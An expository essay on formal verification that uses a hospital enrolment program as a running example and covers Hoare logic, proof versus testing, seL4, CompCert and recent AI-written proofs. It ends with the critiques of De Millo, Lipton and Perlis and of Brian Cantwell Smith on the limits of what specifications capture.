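# Formal verification of algorithms: what a proof establishes, and what it leaves open when inputs and learned criteria are unverified

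## What a proof about a program says

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a specification for every input the specification covers. A specification is a precise statement, in a formal language, of what the program must do. *How can we reason about software?* (Leroy, 2021) traces the idea to three papers: Alan Turing's 1949 paper on checking a large routine, Robert Floyd's 1967 paper on assigning meanings to programs, and C. A. R. Hoare's 1969 paper proposing axioms for programming. The early proofs were done by hand on tiny programs. Software tools now do much of the work, and *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) describes the avionics industry's use of them in certifying flight software.

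The first programs that people proved correct had jobs that a line of algebra can state, such as dividing one whole number by another. Other programs decide who gets a loan or which patient gets extra care. Their inputs come from records that may be wrong, and they may use a learned criterion, meaning a decision rule produced by fitting a model to data rather than written by a person. One can still prove theorems about these programs, and a small hospital example shows what such a theorem contains.

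### The Hoare triple

The standard form of the theorem comes from Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*. It joins a program C to two assertions, a precondition P that the proof assumes about the input and a postcondition Q that it guarantees about the result. In modern notation, this is the Hoare triple {P} C {Q}. *Hoare Logic, Part I*, a chapter of the textbook Software Foundations, defines the triple to mean that if C starts in a state that satisfies P and eventually terminates, the final state satisfies Q. For example, in {X = 0} X := X + 1 {X = 1}, the program adds 1 to X, with := storing the new value.

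A triple doesn't cover runs that start outside P or runs that never end. Hoare's worked example, a program that divides x by y through repeated subtraction, shows why termination matters. The program sets a remainder r to x and a quotient q to 0, then subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q while y ≤ r. The proof uses a loop invariant, an assertion that remains true after every pass through the loop, here x = r + y × q. For 17 divided by 5, the pair (r, q) runs through (17, 0), (12, 1), (7, 2) and (2, 3), and the equation holds each time. When the loop stops, r is also smaller than y, so q and r are the quotient and the remainder.

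Hoare proved this with no precondition. If y is 0, the program subtracts 0 forever, but the triple is still true because it covers only runs that end. This kind of guarantee is called partial correctness. Total correctness also requires a proof that the program terminates.

### The hospital program

Suppose a hospital offers extra care to patients with complicated illnesses, and a program decides whom to enrol. It reads two fields from a patient's record x. One is the number of visits in the past year, a whole number from 0 to 50. The other is a cost band from 0 to 10, in half steps, which grades how much the patient's past care cost. From these the program computes a score:

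s(x) = 0.4 × visits + 0.6 × cost band

The weights 0.4 and 0.6 are the learned part: a statistical procedure chose them to fit past records. The hospital set the threshold at 6.5. The decision itself takes one if-statement:

```
if s(x) ≥ 6.5
then enrolled := yes
else enrolled := no
```

The precondition is that both fields lie in their permitted ranges. The postcondition is that the program enrols the patient exactly when s(x) ≥ 6.5. A patient with 5 visits and cost band 8 scores 2.0 + 4.8 = 6.8, so the program enrols that patient. This is one of the 1,071 different records that the two ranges allow, and the theorem has to hold for all of them.

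The proof takes the two branches in turn. Hoare's rule for assignment gives what must be true beforehand for the postcondition to be true afterwards: the postcondition itself, with the assigned value in place of the variable. In the "then" branch the assigned value is yes, so the postcondition becomes "yes, exactly when s(x) ≥ 6.5", which amounts to s(x) ≥ 6.5. This holds because the program enters the branch only when s(x) ≥ 6.5. In the "else" branch the assigned value is no, so the proof needs s(x) < 6.5, which holds because the program enters this branch only when the test s(x) ≥ 6.5 has failed. Every run goes through one of the two branches and there are no loops, so the program always finishes with the postcondition true.

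Suppose the programmer had typed > instead of ≥. The proof still holds for the "then" branch, since a score above 6.5 is at least 6.5. In the "else" branch, the proof requires s(x) < 6.5, but the failed test establishes only s(x) ≤ 6.5, so the score could be exactly 6.5. A patient with 5 visits and cost band 7.5 has that score (2.0 + 4.5). The specification requires this patient to be enrolled, but the program doesn't enrol them.

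According to the course notes *Lectures 6 and 7*, a proof can fail because the code is incorrect, the specification is incorrect, or nobody has finished the proof. The failure alone does not show which. If the hospital had meant "above 6.5", the code with > would be right and the specification would need correcting. The precondition can also matter. If cost bands were whole numbers, no record could score exactly 6.5, since that would require 2 × visits + 3 × band to equal 32.5. The two versions would then agree on every patient, and the proof for > would succeed once the precondition stated that bands are whole numbers.

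### Proof and testing

Tests can easily miss this error. Only five of the 1,071 possible records score exactly 6.5, so if a tester draws 100 records at random, the faulty program will pass every test about 63 percent of the time. An experienced tester would try the boundary on purpose, but that requires suspecting where the error is, whereas the attempted proof revealed the boundary case without anyone looking for it.

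The gap widens quickly with size. Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, considered a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. There are 2<sup>54</sup> pairs, and at some tens of microseconds per multiplication, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. He concluded that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none, and that a convincing demonstration of correctness has to use the internal structure of the mechanism. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* describes an exception, which is that when the set of inputs is finite, trying every one is a proof. The hospital program would need 1,071 runs, but a real patient record has dozens of fields, which would make trying every input impractical.

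McCarthy (1985), in *Debug Proofs Instead of Programs*, compared debugging by examples to checking a theorem by substituting numbers into it, and wanted programmers to write proofs for a computer to check. But Hoare (2009), in *Retrospective*, wrote that his basic mistake was to set proof against testing, since both supply evidence that a program is correct and fit for use. Tests are still worth keeping because they run the actual program on an actual machine, while a proof usually has to assume that the machine matches its description.

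### What the proof takes on trust

The trusted computing base is everything that a proof assumes works correctly, such as the hardware, the compiler that translates source code into machine instructions, the runtime (software that supports the program while it runs), and the program that checks the proof. Hoare's theorems in 1969 already depended on the implementation obeying his axioms. He wrote that confidence in the results would be "limited only by the reliability of the electronics" if the compiler and hardware design were also proved correct.

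This assumption can fail in arithmetic. Computers store numbers in limited space, and Hoare described three things that may happen when a result is too large: the program stops, the machine substitutes the largest number it can hold, or the count wraps round to zero and starts again. Suppose the hospital's programmer avoids fractions by counting cost in half bands and multiplying everything by ten, so the test becomes 4 × visits + 3 × half-bands ≥ 65. In ordinary arithmetic this is the same test. A patient with 50 visits and the top cost band gets 200 + 60 = 260, the highest possible score. If the machine keeps the total in a single byte, which holds numbers up to 255, and wraps round, then 260 becomes 4 and the program turns the patient away. The proof is correct for ordinary whole numbers, but the machine does not compute with them. Hoare's remedy was to add the machine's treatment of large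 numbers to the proof as an explicit precondition.

Dijkstra admitted a related mistake. His team's implementation of the language ALGOL 60 treated two numbers as equal even if they differed in the last digit, so a = b and b = c no longer implied a = c. Any proof that used that step would not have held for programs run on that implementation.

Engineers can shrink the trusted base by proving parts of it. Urban and Miné describe how avionics developers combine several tools to do this. Frama-C proves properties of individual C functions, assuming that the code contains no invalid memory references or arithmetic overflow. Astrée checks the whole program for those errors. CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof, then carries the results over to the machine code, provided the source is free of the errors Astrée checks for. Under the aviation standard DO-178C, a result about source code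 counts for the compiled program only if the developer has also certified the compilation. Engineers must still assume at least that the chip matches its design.

### Rice's theorem

No tool can take any program and any specification and always report correctly whether the two agree. This follows from a theorem that Rice (1953) proved in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*. In terms of programs, the theorem is that for any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack, no general method can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has the property. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as its length, which are easy to check.

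The usual argument uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops. If a checker could determine, for any program, whether it makes the right enrolment decision on every record, it could also solve the halting problem. For any program H, we can build a new program that runs H, discards the result, and then runs the correct hospital code. The new program makes the right decisions if H stops and makes none if H does not. The checker would therefore determine whether any given H stops, and Turing showed in 1936 that no method can do that for every program.

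Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but it allows proofs about particular programs, such as the proof about the hospital program, which needed two short cases. Rice wrote, "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." Programmers also have some idea of why their programs should work, and a proof can follow that idea.

The theorem forces every general tool to give something up. According to Urban and Miné, this can be full automation, generality (so the tool handles only some programs) or completeness (so the tool sometimes fails to confirm a correct program). *User Experience with Language-Independent Formal Verification* (2019) explains that without full automation, users must supply the loop invariants themselves, which non-experts find hard to do. A formal method should still be sound, meaning that any property the tool establishes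 holds of the program's runs. However, *Software is infrastructure* (2025) notes a movement in favour of "soundy" tools, which are sound for most of a programming language and knowingly unsound for the rest.

### The main methods

Deductive proof continues Hoare's approach. The user supplies a program and its specification, and a tool generates logical statements that together imply the program meets the specification. An automatic solver can prove many of these statements. In the avionics work that Urban and Miné report, solvers proved 95 percent, and engineers had to help with the rest. For harder theorems, people write the proof in a proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle, and a small trusted core of the software checks every step. Deductive proof can establish very detailed properties over infinitely many inputs. For example, the Coq proof of the CompCert compiler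 shows that compiled code behaves as its source does. The method requires skilled labour, and failure to find a proof is not evidence that the program is wrong.

Model checking, which two pairs of researchers invented independently in the early 1980s, explores every state that a finite model of a system can reach. On the version of the hospital program with >, a model checker would search the possible records and find a counterexample, such as 5 visits and band 7.5. The method is automatic, and for a finite model it either proves the property or finds a counterexample. It can also check properties over time, such as whether every request eventually gets an answer. The number of states multiplies with each added component, so the user must check a simplified model of a large system, and the result may not hold for the system itself. A variant called bounded model checking checks only runs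 up to a fixed length, which is good for finding errors but cannot rule them out in longer runs.

Abstract interpretation, a theory that Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in the late 1970s, replaces exact values with approximations that include every value that could occur. For example, if visits lie between 0 and 50 and half-bands between 0 and 20, an analyser can calculate that 4 × visits + 3 × half-bands lies between 0 and 260. This would show that the total might not fit in one byte, without running the program on any patient's data. Such tools are fully automatic and can handle very large programs; Astrée can analyse a few million lines of C. If a tool reports no errors, the program has none of the kinds it checks for. But approximation loses information, so the tool may also warn of errors that cannot occur. An analyser that tracks only ranges would compute visits − visits as between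 −50 and 50, although the answer is always 0. It would also lose the link between a patient's score and the decision, so it could not establish the hospital's postcondition.

### Three things outside the theorem

The theorem about the hospital program is the same whichever method proves it. It relates the two numbers in the record to the value of one variable, but does not cover three facts that matter to the patient.

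The patient's record may be wrong. If a clerk enters 2 visits for someone who made 5, a patient in cost band 8 scores 5.6 instead of 6.8, and the program refuses enrolment. The recorded visit count and cost band are both within their permitted ranges, so the precondition holds. The postcondition also holds, because 5.6 is below the threshold.

The score may not measure need, because it combines visits and past cost, and a seriously ill patient who has seldom managed to see a doctor will have little of either. Such a patient, with 1 visit and cost band 3, scores 2.2. The proof would be just as valid if the weights were 0.6 and 0.4, or if the program calculated the score from something unrelated to need, such as the digits of the patient's telephone number, provided that the specification contained the same formula.

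Enrolment in the extra care may not make anyone healthier. The program finishes when it stores "yes" in a variable, so determining whether the care helps requires medical evidence.

Hoare wrote in 1969 that what matters most about a program is whether it carries out its user's intentions. His techniques apply if those intentions can be stated as assertions about the values of variables, a condition that all three cases fail to meet. The hospital's program has variables for recorded visits, cost band and enrolment, but none for the visits the patient really made, how ill the patient is, or what the care will achieve. A programmer could add such variables, but somebody would still have to supply their values from outside the program.

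## The case for proof: verified code has very few defects

People who accept such a theorem still disagree about how much trust it justifies. The most confident make two arguments. First, many failures come from slips in the code, such as typing > for ≥. Testing misses some of these slips, whereas a proved program should have almost none. Second, proof used to take too much work for ordinary software, and language models are greatly reducing that work. Proof doesn't help a patient whose visits a clerk mistyped, but it would remove one large source of failure.

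### The seL4 microkernel

The kernel is the part of an operating system that has unlimited access to the hardware, so an error in it can undermine every other program on the machine. A microkernel keeps this part as small as possible. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported a proof in Isabelle about a microkernel with 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code.

The team described the kernel at three levels. An abstract specification, 4,900 lines long, describes the effect of each request a program can make to the kernel. An executable specification, which a tool translated from a Haskell prototype, adds the data structures and algorithms. The C code adds the details that make the kernel fast. The team proved that the C code refines the abstract specification, meaning that the kernel never does anything the specification doesn't allow.

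The proof goes one step at a time. For each pair of neighbouring levels, the team defined a relation R that matches states of the lower level with states of the upper one. Suppose R matches a lower state s with an upper state σ, and the lower level can move from s to s′. The team had to show that the upper level can move from σ to some state σ′ that R matches with s′. If the two levels start in matching states, they therefore still match after any number of steps. The team proved this for the two specifications, then for the executable specification and the C code, and the two results combine into the theorem.

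The proof implies that the kernel never crashes, never follows an invalid pointer and never gets stuck in a loop while handling a request. This holds even if a user program is malicious, because the formal model lets user programs change the memory they can reach in any way. Most of the work went into more than 150 invariants, which are like the equation x = r + y × q in Hoare's division program but far harder to maintain. One invariant is that every reference the kernel might use points to an object of the right type, and the team had to show that no kernel operation breaks it.

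The 2009 theorem assumes the correctness of the C compiler, the assembly code, about 1,200 lines of kernel startup code, the management of the processor's caches, and the hardware. It covers only machines with one processor. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes the team's later proof that the kernel's binary code correctly implements the C, so the compiler no longer has to be trusted.

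The original proof took about 20 person-years, compared with 2.2 for designing and writing the kernel. Nine of the 20 went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse, and 11 into the proof of seL4 itself. Klein and colleagues estimated that a second kernel built the same way would need about 8 person-years in total, twice what a standard cost model gives for ordinary development. Among later changes, one new request that combined existing ones took a day to write and less than a week to prove. A redesign of how programs reply to one another touched less than 5 percent of the code but took about a person-year, because it broke assumptions that much of the proof depended on.

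The proof also exposed 144 defects in the C code. Student projects and a port to another type of processor had already turned up 16 before work on the code's proof started in earnest. The total comes to about 18 defects for every 1,000 lines. Most were typing mistakes, misreadings of the specification, or places that a programmer had forgotten to update. In one, the hardware signalled "no interrupt" with the value 0xFF, but the code checked for zero. Many of these mistakes could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. This is only a loose comparison with testing, since the 16 came from people using the kernel and not from a thorough test campaign. But it does show how many ordinary errors can survive in code that people are already running.

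### CompCert and random testing

A compiler bug is hard to find because the source code is correct and only the machine code is wrong. Xavier Leroy's verified C compiler, CompCert, has a proof that if it accepts a program and the C language defines what that program does, the compiled code does something the source allows. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) dates the compiler to 2005 and counts it among the first large successes of software verification. According to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), the proofs take eight times as many lines as the compiler. The ratio for seL4 is about 23, with 200,000 lines of Isabelle for 8,700 lines of C.

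CompCert's theorem covers the stages that transform and optimise a program. In early versions, it did not cover the front end, which reads the C text, or the code that prints the result. The guarantee also depends on the correctness of the proof assistant and of the compiler that builds CompCert.

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) tested compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs that each have one correct result. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and ran the compiled versions. If two versions gave different results, at least one compiler had made a mistake. Over three years, the team reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

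The researchers also found bugs in CompCert's unverified front end, but none in its verified optimisation stages, where the other compilers had many. They then spent about six CPU-years (equivalent to one processor running for six years) testing a newer version and could not make it produce wrong code.

An unverified compiler can eventually pass this test too. In July 2019 John Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, ran a million tests overnight on LLVM, a widely used compiler, and found no crashes or wrong code. By then LLVM's developers had spent years fixing the bugs Csmith found, and any that remained were of kinds that Csmith's random programs rarely trigger. CompCert's optimisation stages needed no such repairs, and their proof also covers programs that Csmith would never generate.

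### Three verified distributed systems

A distributed system runs on several machines that exchange messages, and it has to keep working when messages go missing or machines fail. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) used code review and testing to look for bugs in three such systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16 bugs, many of them serious, including some that crashed servers or returned incorrect results.

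People shared the news as evidence that verified systems contain bugs like any others. Faria (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a post to a system safety mailing list, replied by quoting the paper. The bugs were at the boundary between verified components and everything else: in the specifications, the auxiliary tools, and the shim layer, the unproved code that connects a proved protocol to the operating system. The researchers had also searched for errors in the protocols themselves for more than eight months and found none.

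MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, explains how such bugs arise. A verified protocol has to call an ordinary operating system to send messages, and the proof assumes that the call behaves a certain way. If the assumption is wrong, the theorem is still valid but doesn't describe the running system. A specification can also be too weak. For example, it may leave open whether the system is allowed to carry out a request twice when a client resends it.

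### Fuzzing lean-zip

Fuzzing means running a program on many generated inputs to make it fail. In April 2026 a programmer fuzzed lean-zip, a compression library that ten AI agents had written and proved correct in Lean. The results appear in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*.

The library's main theorem concerns a round trip. For every sequence of bytes d shorter than 1 gigabyte, and every compression level ℓ:

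decompress(compress(d, ℓ)) = d

The theorem guarantees that data compressed and then decompressed by the program comes back unchanged. It does not cover files that another program produced or an attacker built by hand, which are mostly what a fuzzer tries.

The programmer removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude, the AI agent doing the search, would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours on six parts of the library, including extraction, compression and decompression. It also wrote 48 hostile files based on known attacks on zlib, the standard compression library. After 105,823,818 executions, error-detection tools had found no memory errors in the verified code, such as reads or writes outside an array or uses of memory the program had already released.

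The search did find two faults. One was in the archive parser, the part of lean-zip that reads a ZIP file's header. The header gives the size of the compressed data that follows, and the parser requested that much memory without checking the figure against the size of the file. A 156-byte file whose header gave a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) made the program run out of memory and stop. The developers had proved nothing about this parser. The ordinary unzip program checks the figure and rejects such a file.

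The second fault was in Lean's runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes of memory, and on a 64-bit machine this sum wraps round at 2<sup>64</sup>, just as the hospital total wrapped from 260 to 4. If n is 2<sup>64</sup> − 1, the runtime reserves only 23 bytes, and the calling function may then write far more than that, overwriting other parts of memory. The fault affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time, and so every program that relied on the faulty function, whatever anyone had proved about that program. A size check in the archive parser would have blocked this particular attack but left the fault in place.

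### Where the defects remained

None of the three searches found a program that violated a proved property while the proof's assumptions held. The errors they found were in unproved code next to the proved code, in tools and runtime whose correctness was assumed in the proofs, and in specifications. This is stronger evidence than a clean test report usually gives, because the proof is already a reason to believe the code is correct, and the searches check whether its assumptions are good enough in practice. A mistaken model of the C language or a faulty proof checker could have let ordinary bugs into proved code, and testing on this scale had a fair chance of exposing them.

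It is harder to tell how much of the low defect rate is due to proof. Teams that verify software are often careful in other ways, and they choose simple designs because these are easier to prove. The seL4 team, for example, kept interrupts mostly disabled while the kernel runs. Jones (2017), replying to Faria under the same title, objected that Fonseca's team had compared verified systems with unverified ones, when it would have been more useful to compare them with systems built with the same resources using other methods. None of the three studies made that comparison, so they support the claim that proved code has very few defects, but not that proof is the way to achieve this with the fewest resources.

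The findings also suggest that the if-statement would be the safest part of a verified hospital program. A team that proved only the if-statement should expect its bugs in the surrounding code, which fetches the record from a database, converts the fields and passes the decision to the ward.

### The falling cost of proofs

Extending the proof to that surrounding code has usually been too expensive. Language models could change this because a program can check the proofs they write, a check that ordinary code lacks. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, pointed out that a model's nonsense does no harm here, because the proof checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again.

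Early results with AI agents writing proofs were mixed. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* found that an AI coding agent could complete many complex proof steps alone but still needed an expert to manage the project. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a Rocq proof that every transaction a blockchain accepts can pay its fees. The proof took four person-weeks by hand in July 2025. The company later guessed that agents could do more than 95 percent of that work, but it had not measured this.

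The largest gains on record are in mathematics. TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* reports that an internal Anthropic model translated the theorem's proof into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, largely without supervision, although the company had expected the task to take several years. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, called it an "extraordinary autoformalization achievement" and judged such proofs robust enough for others to build on.

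No person can read a proof of that length, so confidence in it depends on the checker. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that Lean's trusted core, called the kernel, has had bugs, but that programmers have written versions of it in several languages. The same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them, so running a proof through more than one kernel gives a partly independent check.

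### Proofs for 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes applying the same approach to existing software. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a verification company, and used Claude to prove properties of 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes widely used software.

The project avoided the laborious step of writing a specification for each library by using fuzz tests, which already contain a simple one. A fuzz test is a small program that passes a string of bytes to the library and fails if anything crashes. A fuzzer runs this program on as many strings as time allows. Anthropic and Theorem restated the expected outcome, no crash, as a claim about all strings up to a certain size. Claude wrote proofs of these claims, and Rocq's kernel checked them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's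 No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) puts the total at 239 entry points, the places where individual tests enter a library. The work took a few weeks.

"Does not crash" here means that for every input smaller than 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, with no memory-safety error and no failed assertion (a check the programmer wrote into the code). There are more than 2<sup>500,000,000</sup> such inputs, so fuzzing could never cover a noticeable share of them.

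The property is still much weaker than the one for seL4, because a library can return a wrong answer every time without crashing. The hospital program with > in place of ≥ would satisfy a no-crash theorem, because it doesn't crash when it wrongly turns away the patient who scores exactly 6.5. The few weeks that Anthropic reports are therefore not directly comparable with seL4's 20 person-years, although 123 libraries contain far more code than one microkernel.

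The theorems are about compiled code for RISC-V, a processor design. Like the later seL4 proof, they don't rely on the C compiler being correct. They do assume a mathematical model of the machine, in which a single-threaded program with all its libraries built in runs on a simplified Linux with a fixed amount of memory. They don't cover programs with several threads. They also don't cover the same library compiled for an ordinary laptop's processor, which is different machine code, although most errors in the source would show up in both versions.

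The attempted proofs exposed hundreds of hidden bugs, according to the RBC-Ukraine news report *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software"). One was a counter that could fall below zero during decompression and cause a write outside the permitted memory. Another, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory, which a fuzzer would be unlikely to try. A third was a vulnerability in libexpat, a popular library for reading XML files. Claude patched the bugs it found and wrote new proofs for the patched programs. Those proofs apply only to the repaired code, so they give no assurance to users who still have the old version.

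Anthropic itself warns that verified software can still have bugs, because each guarantee covers only the properties, inputs and assumptions stated in its proof. Anthropic also expects verification costs to fall further as models improve and new proofs reuse old ones.

Anthropic was reporting on its own model, so the claims that others cannot easily check call for the most caution. Anyone with the files can check the proofs in Rocq, and their validity does not depend on who produced them. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic published the proofs for targets that needed no code changes, along with specifications for the targets it could not prove, and invited others to verify them. Rocq cannot check whether the models of RISC-V and Linux are accurate, so outsiders would have to judge that themselves. The length of the project and the amount of human help it needed are harder still to confirm.

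Accounts differ even on basic figures. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives its total in the title, while *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts it at a billion. Keles, who has argued for two years that verifiability limits how much people can gain from AI, treats the project as a sign that AI has brought proof into the mainstream. But he adds that the label "formally verified" does not make him confident in a system, because people mean very different things by it and verified systems can still have bugs. His essay is a commentary, and he does not rerun the proofs.

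### Whether proof will become routine

Several people expect verification to spread quickly. In December 2025, Kleppmann predicted that AI would make it mainstream, partly because AI lowers the cost and partly because nobody wants to review all the code that AI now writes. He would prefer machine-written code with a proof to handmade code without one. Leonardo de Moura, who invented Lean, presented lean-zip as software that its makers had verified end to end. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that AI can automate the hardest part of verification, so developers may be able to prove that code is free of whole classes of vulnerabilities instead of racing to patch them one at a time.

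In *Cyber Defence*, Metz quotes Clark Barrett, a Stanford professor who helps run a verification start-up and is similarly optimistic. Companies like his hope to do in hours or days what takes experts years by hand. Barrett and Galois both sell this kind of work, and de Moura's language benefits if the work succeeds, so their forecasts deserve some skepticism. The results in mathematics and on the 123 libraries make those forecasts more believable than they would have been two years earlier.

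Metz also gives reasons for doubt. Training a model to verify software is harder than training it to prove mathematics, because software is messier and lacks rules settled centuries ago. Someone has to write down how an application should behave before a model can prove anything about it, and designers cannot foresee everything users will do.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss a widely shared success by Boris Cherny, who leads the coding tool Claude Code at Anthropic. Cherny had a model translate one of the company's software kits into formal languages, mainly Lean, and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, accept that the bugs were real but deny that the exercise showed the code to be correct, since the model had also written the description of the code that it reasoned about. In their view,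 now that proofs are easy to produce, the hard part is choosing the right specification and assumptions.

A later experiment by Anthropic gives a rough measure of that difficulty. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test on 21 known logic bugs, in which a program breaks a rule about what it should do, often without crashing. In one method, the model tried to argue informally, without a proof checker, that the code was correct, and looked for places where the argument failed. It found 8 of the bugs when it had to work out the rule from the source code, and all 21 when the researchers supplied the rule.

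## The case against relying on proof: it only compares a program with its specification

Verified code has few defects measured against its specification, but the specification may be wrong. Critics were making this complaint in the 1970s, and computer scientists, mathematicians and philosophers argued about it in their professional societies' magazines between 1979 and 1990. The critics raised three separate objections: nobody reads program proofs closely enough to justify believing them, a proof compares two formal descriptions with each other but not with the world, and no proof can guarantee what a physical machine will do. Language models have since begun to write formal statements as well as proofs, so researchers can now measure how often these statements differ from what their authors meant.

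### Proofs that nobody reads

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, began by arguing that a proof alone doesn't convince mathematicians that a theorem is true, because published proofs are often wrong. Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before Heawood found the flaw. Closer to the paper's own time, an American and a Japanese group announced contradictory results about the same topological object. They exchanged proofs, and neither group could find a mistake in the other's. The Japanese group reconsidered only after a third team produced a proof that supported the Americans.

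De Millo and colleagues argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because colleagues have heard it explained at a blackboard, restated it in their own terms, generalised it and used it in other proofs. Program proofs, they said, get none of this attention because they are long, shallow and dull. They imagined a programmer who feeds a 300-line program into an automatic verifier and gets back a 20,000-line proof with the message "VERIFIED". Nobody will read the proof, so the programmer has to take the message on faith. They feared that such faith would also make failures worse. Euclid was a programming language meant for verification, and its designers made no special provision for handling run-time errors because they expected people to verify every program written in it.

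The paper predicted that no real program of any size would ever receive the message. It also predicted that an existing proof would be little help once somebody changed the program, since altering a single line can change a program's behaviour completely.

Most of the letters in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*, published in Communications of the ACM, praised the paper. Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist at SRI International, disagreed. A theorem either follows from its axioms or doesn't, he wrote, and a "general election" can't decide which. He compared testing to geometry before Euclid, when people could only try a theorem on a few diagrams, and an unproved program to a conjecture. He did accept a human standard of proof, under which programmers who publish a program should have to convince readers that it is correct, as mathematicians do with their theorems.

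A much longer letter in the same issue dealt with unreadable proofs. Its writer pointed out that nobody reads the machine code a compiler produces either, yet people trust the compiler. The writer calculated that a computer could check all 1,907 pages of formulas in *Principia Mathematica*, an attempt to derive mathematics from logic, in less than two hours. McCarthy, who also wanted computers to check proofs, announced a defence against De Millo and colleagues in his 1985 note, but the draft ends before he gives it.

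The proofs of seL4 and CompCert have since refuted the prediction that no real system would pass verification. The record on changed programs is mixed, because the seL4 team could update its proof quickly for some changes but not for others. The worry about blind faith is also much weaker now, because everyone who uses the same proof assistant relies on the same small core to check proofs, so errors in that core come to light through use, as errors in a popular theorem do.

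De Millo and colleagues pointed out that people state what they want from a program informally, while the program is formal, so somebody has to make an informal step from one to the other. No proof covers that step. They added that agreement between a program and its specification is worth something only if people derived the two independently. In practice, programmers who find a mismatch revise one with the other in mind until the two agree.

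The long letter accepted the first of these points and distinguished program correctness, which is agreement with the specification, from specification correctness, which is agreement with what users want. A proof can establish the first but not the second, because "we have no way of proving what users want." For instance, a verified program might send a cheque for $0.00 because its specification didn't forbid it. The letter still defended proof, because a good specification is no use if the program departs from it.

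Another correspondent, Richard Hill, thought the effort should go into specifications, which in his experience caused the expensive errors. He cited a survey of 69 data-processing organisations, whose staff spent 48 percent of their hours maintaining and enhancing existing programs. Emergency fixes and routine debugging took 17 percent of that time, while enhancements for users took 40 percent. The comparison probably overstates his case, because some of those users must have wanted something new, which does not mean the original specification was wrong.

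### The moon over Thule

On 5 October 1960 the American missile-warning station at Thule, in Greenland, reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The people who met to assess the threat doubted it because international tension was fairly low, the system was new, and the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, was in New York. The radar had picked up its own signals bouncing back from the moon, which had risen.

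In *The Limits of Correctness*, Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) thought that a proof of the warning system would not have prevented the alarm. The designers had not foreseen the moon's reflection, so there was no reason to expect a specification to cover it, and a program could have met that specification perfectly and still raised the alarm.

Smith distinguishes the program, the model and the world. A model is a simplified picture of the world, and designers have to choose one before they can write anything down. A model for giving drugs might include a patient's weight but not the patient's taste in music. A traffic model may assume that every vehicle contains enough metal to trigger a detector under the road, in which case the lights don't change for a cyclist. Designers write both the program and the specification in terms of the model. A proof compares the program with the specification,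 but it doesn't compare the model with the world. Smith therefore thought it "somewhere between misleading and immoral" to call the result correctness, and proposed "relative consistency" instead.

A specification can also go wrong when the world is not involved at all. Smith's example is a program that factors numbers, with this specification:

Given a number C, produce numbers A and B such that A × B = C.

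Suppose a specification says that a program given a number C must return two numbers A and B such that A × B = C. A programmer proves that a program meets this specification, gives it 14, and expects 2 and 7. The program returns 1 and 14. The proof is valid, because the program returns 1 and C for every number, and 1 × C = C. The programmer then adds the conditions A ≠ 1 and B ≠ 1, but a program that returns −1 and −14 meets the new version. Requiring both numbers to be whole and greater than 1 would rule that out. But no program could then meet the specification for 13, which has no such factors, so the specification would also need a precondition that excludes prime numbers.

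Smith saw some use in such proofs, because preparing one forces people to state their model fully, and they often find bugs like the one with 1 and 14 along the way. His objection also applies to testing, since a tester who works from the same model as the programmer won't think of the moon either. Smith made the same complaint about simulations.

Designers can reply that once somebody has thought of the moon, they can add it to the model and the specification. Smith answered that the list of things to include has no natural end. He imagined ordering a refrigerator under a contract that required a temperature between 3 and 6 degrees, a limit of 200 watts and a volume of half a cubic metre. A cold plastic bag might meet those terms, and a sound refrigerator would violate them if its owner unplugged it or put a running toaster inside. People who read contracts fill such gaps with common sense,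 which the programs of the time lacked.

How much this matters depends on the program. Smith granted that some subjects, such as warehouse stock, have clear and regular objects that a model can capture fairly well, while others, such as negotiations, do not. A compression library like lean-zip is an easy case, because its theorem is about strings of bytes and its input is a string of bytes. The hospital program is a hard case, because its model of a patient consists of two numbers. The model omits illness that has never led to a visit or a bill, just as the model at Thule omitted the moon.

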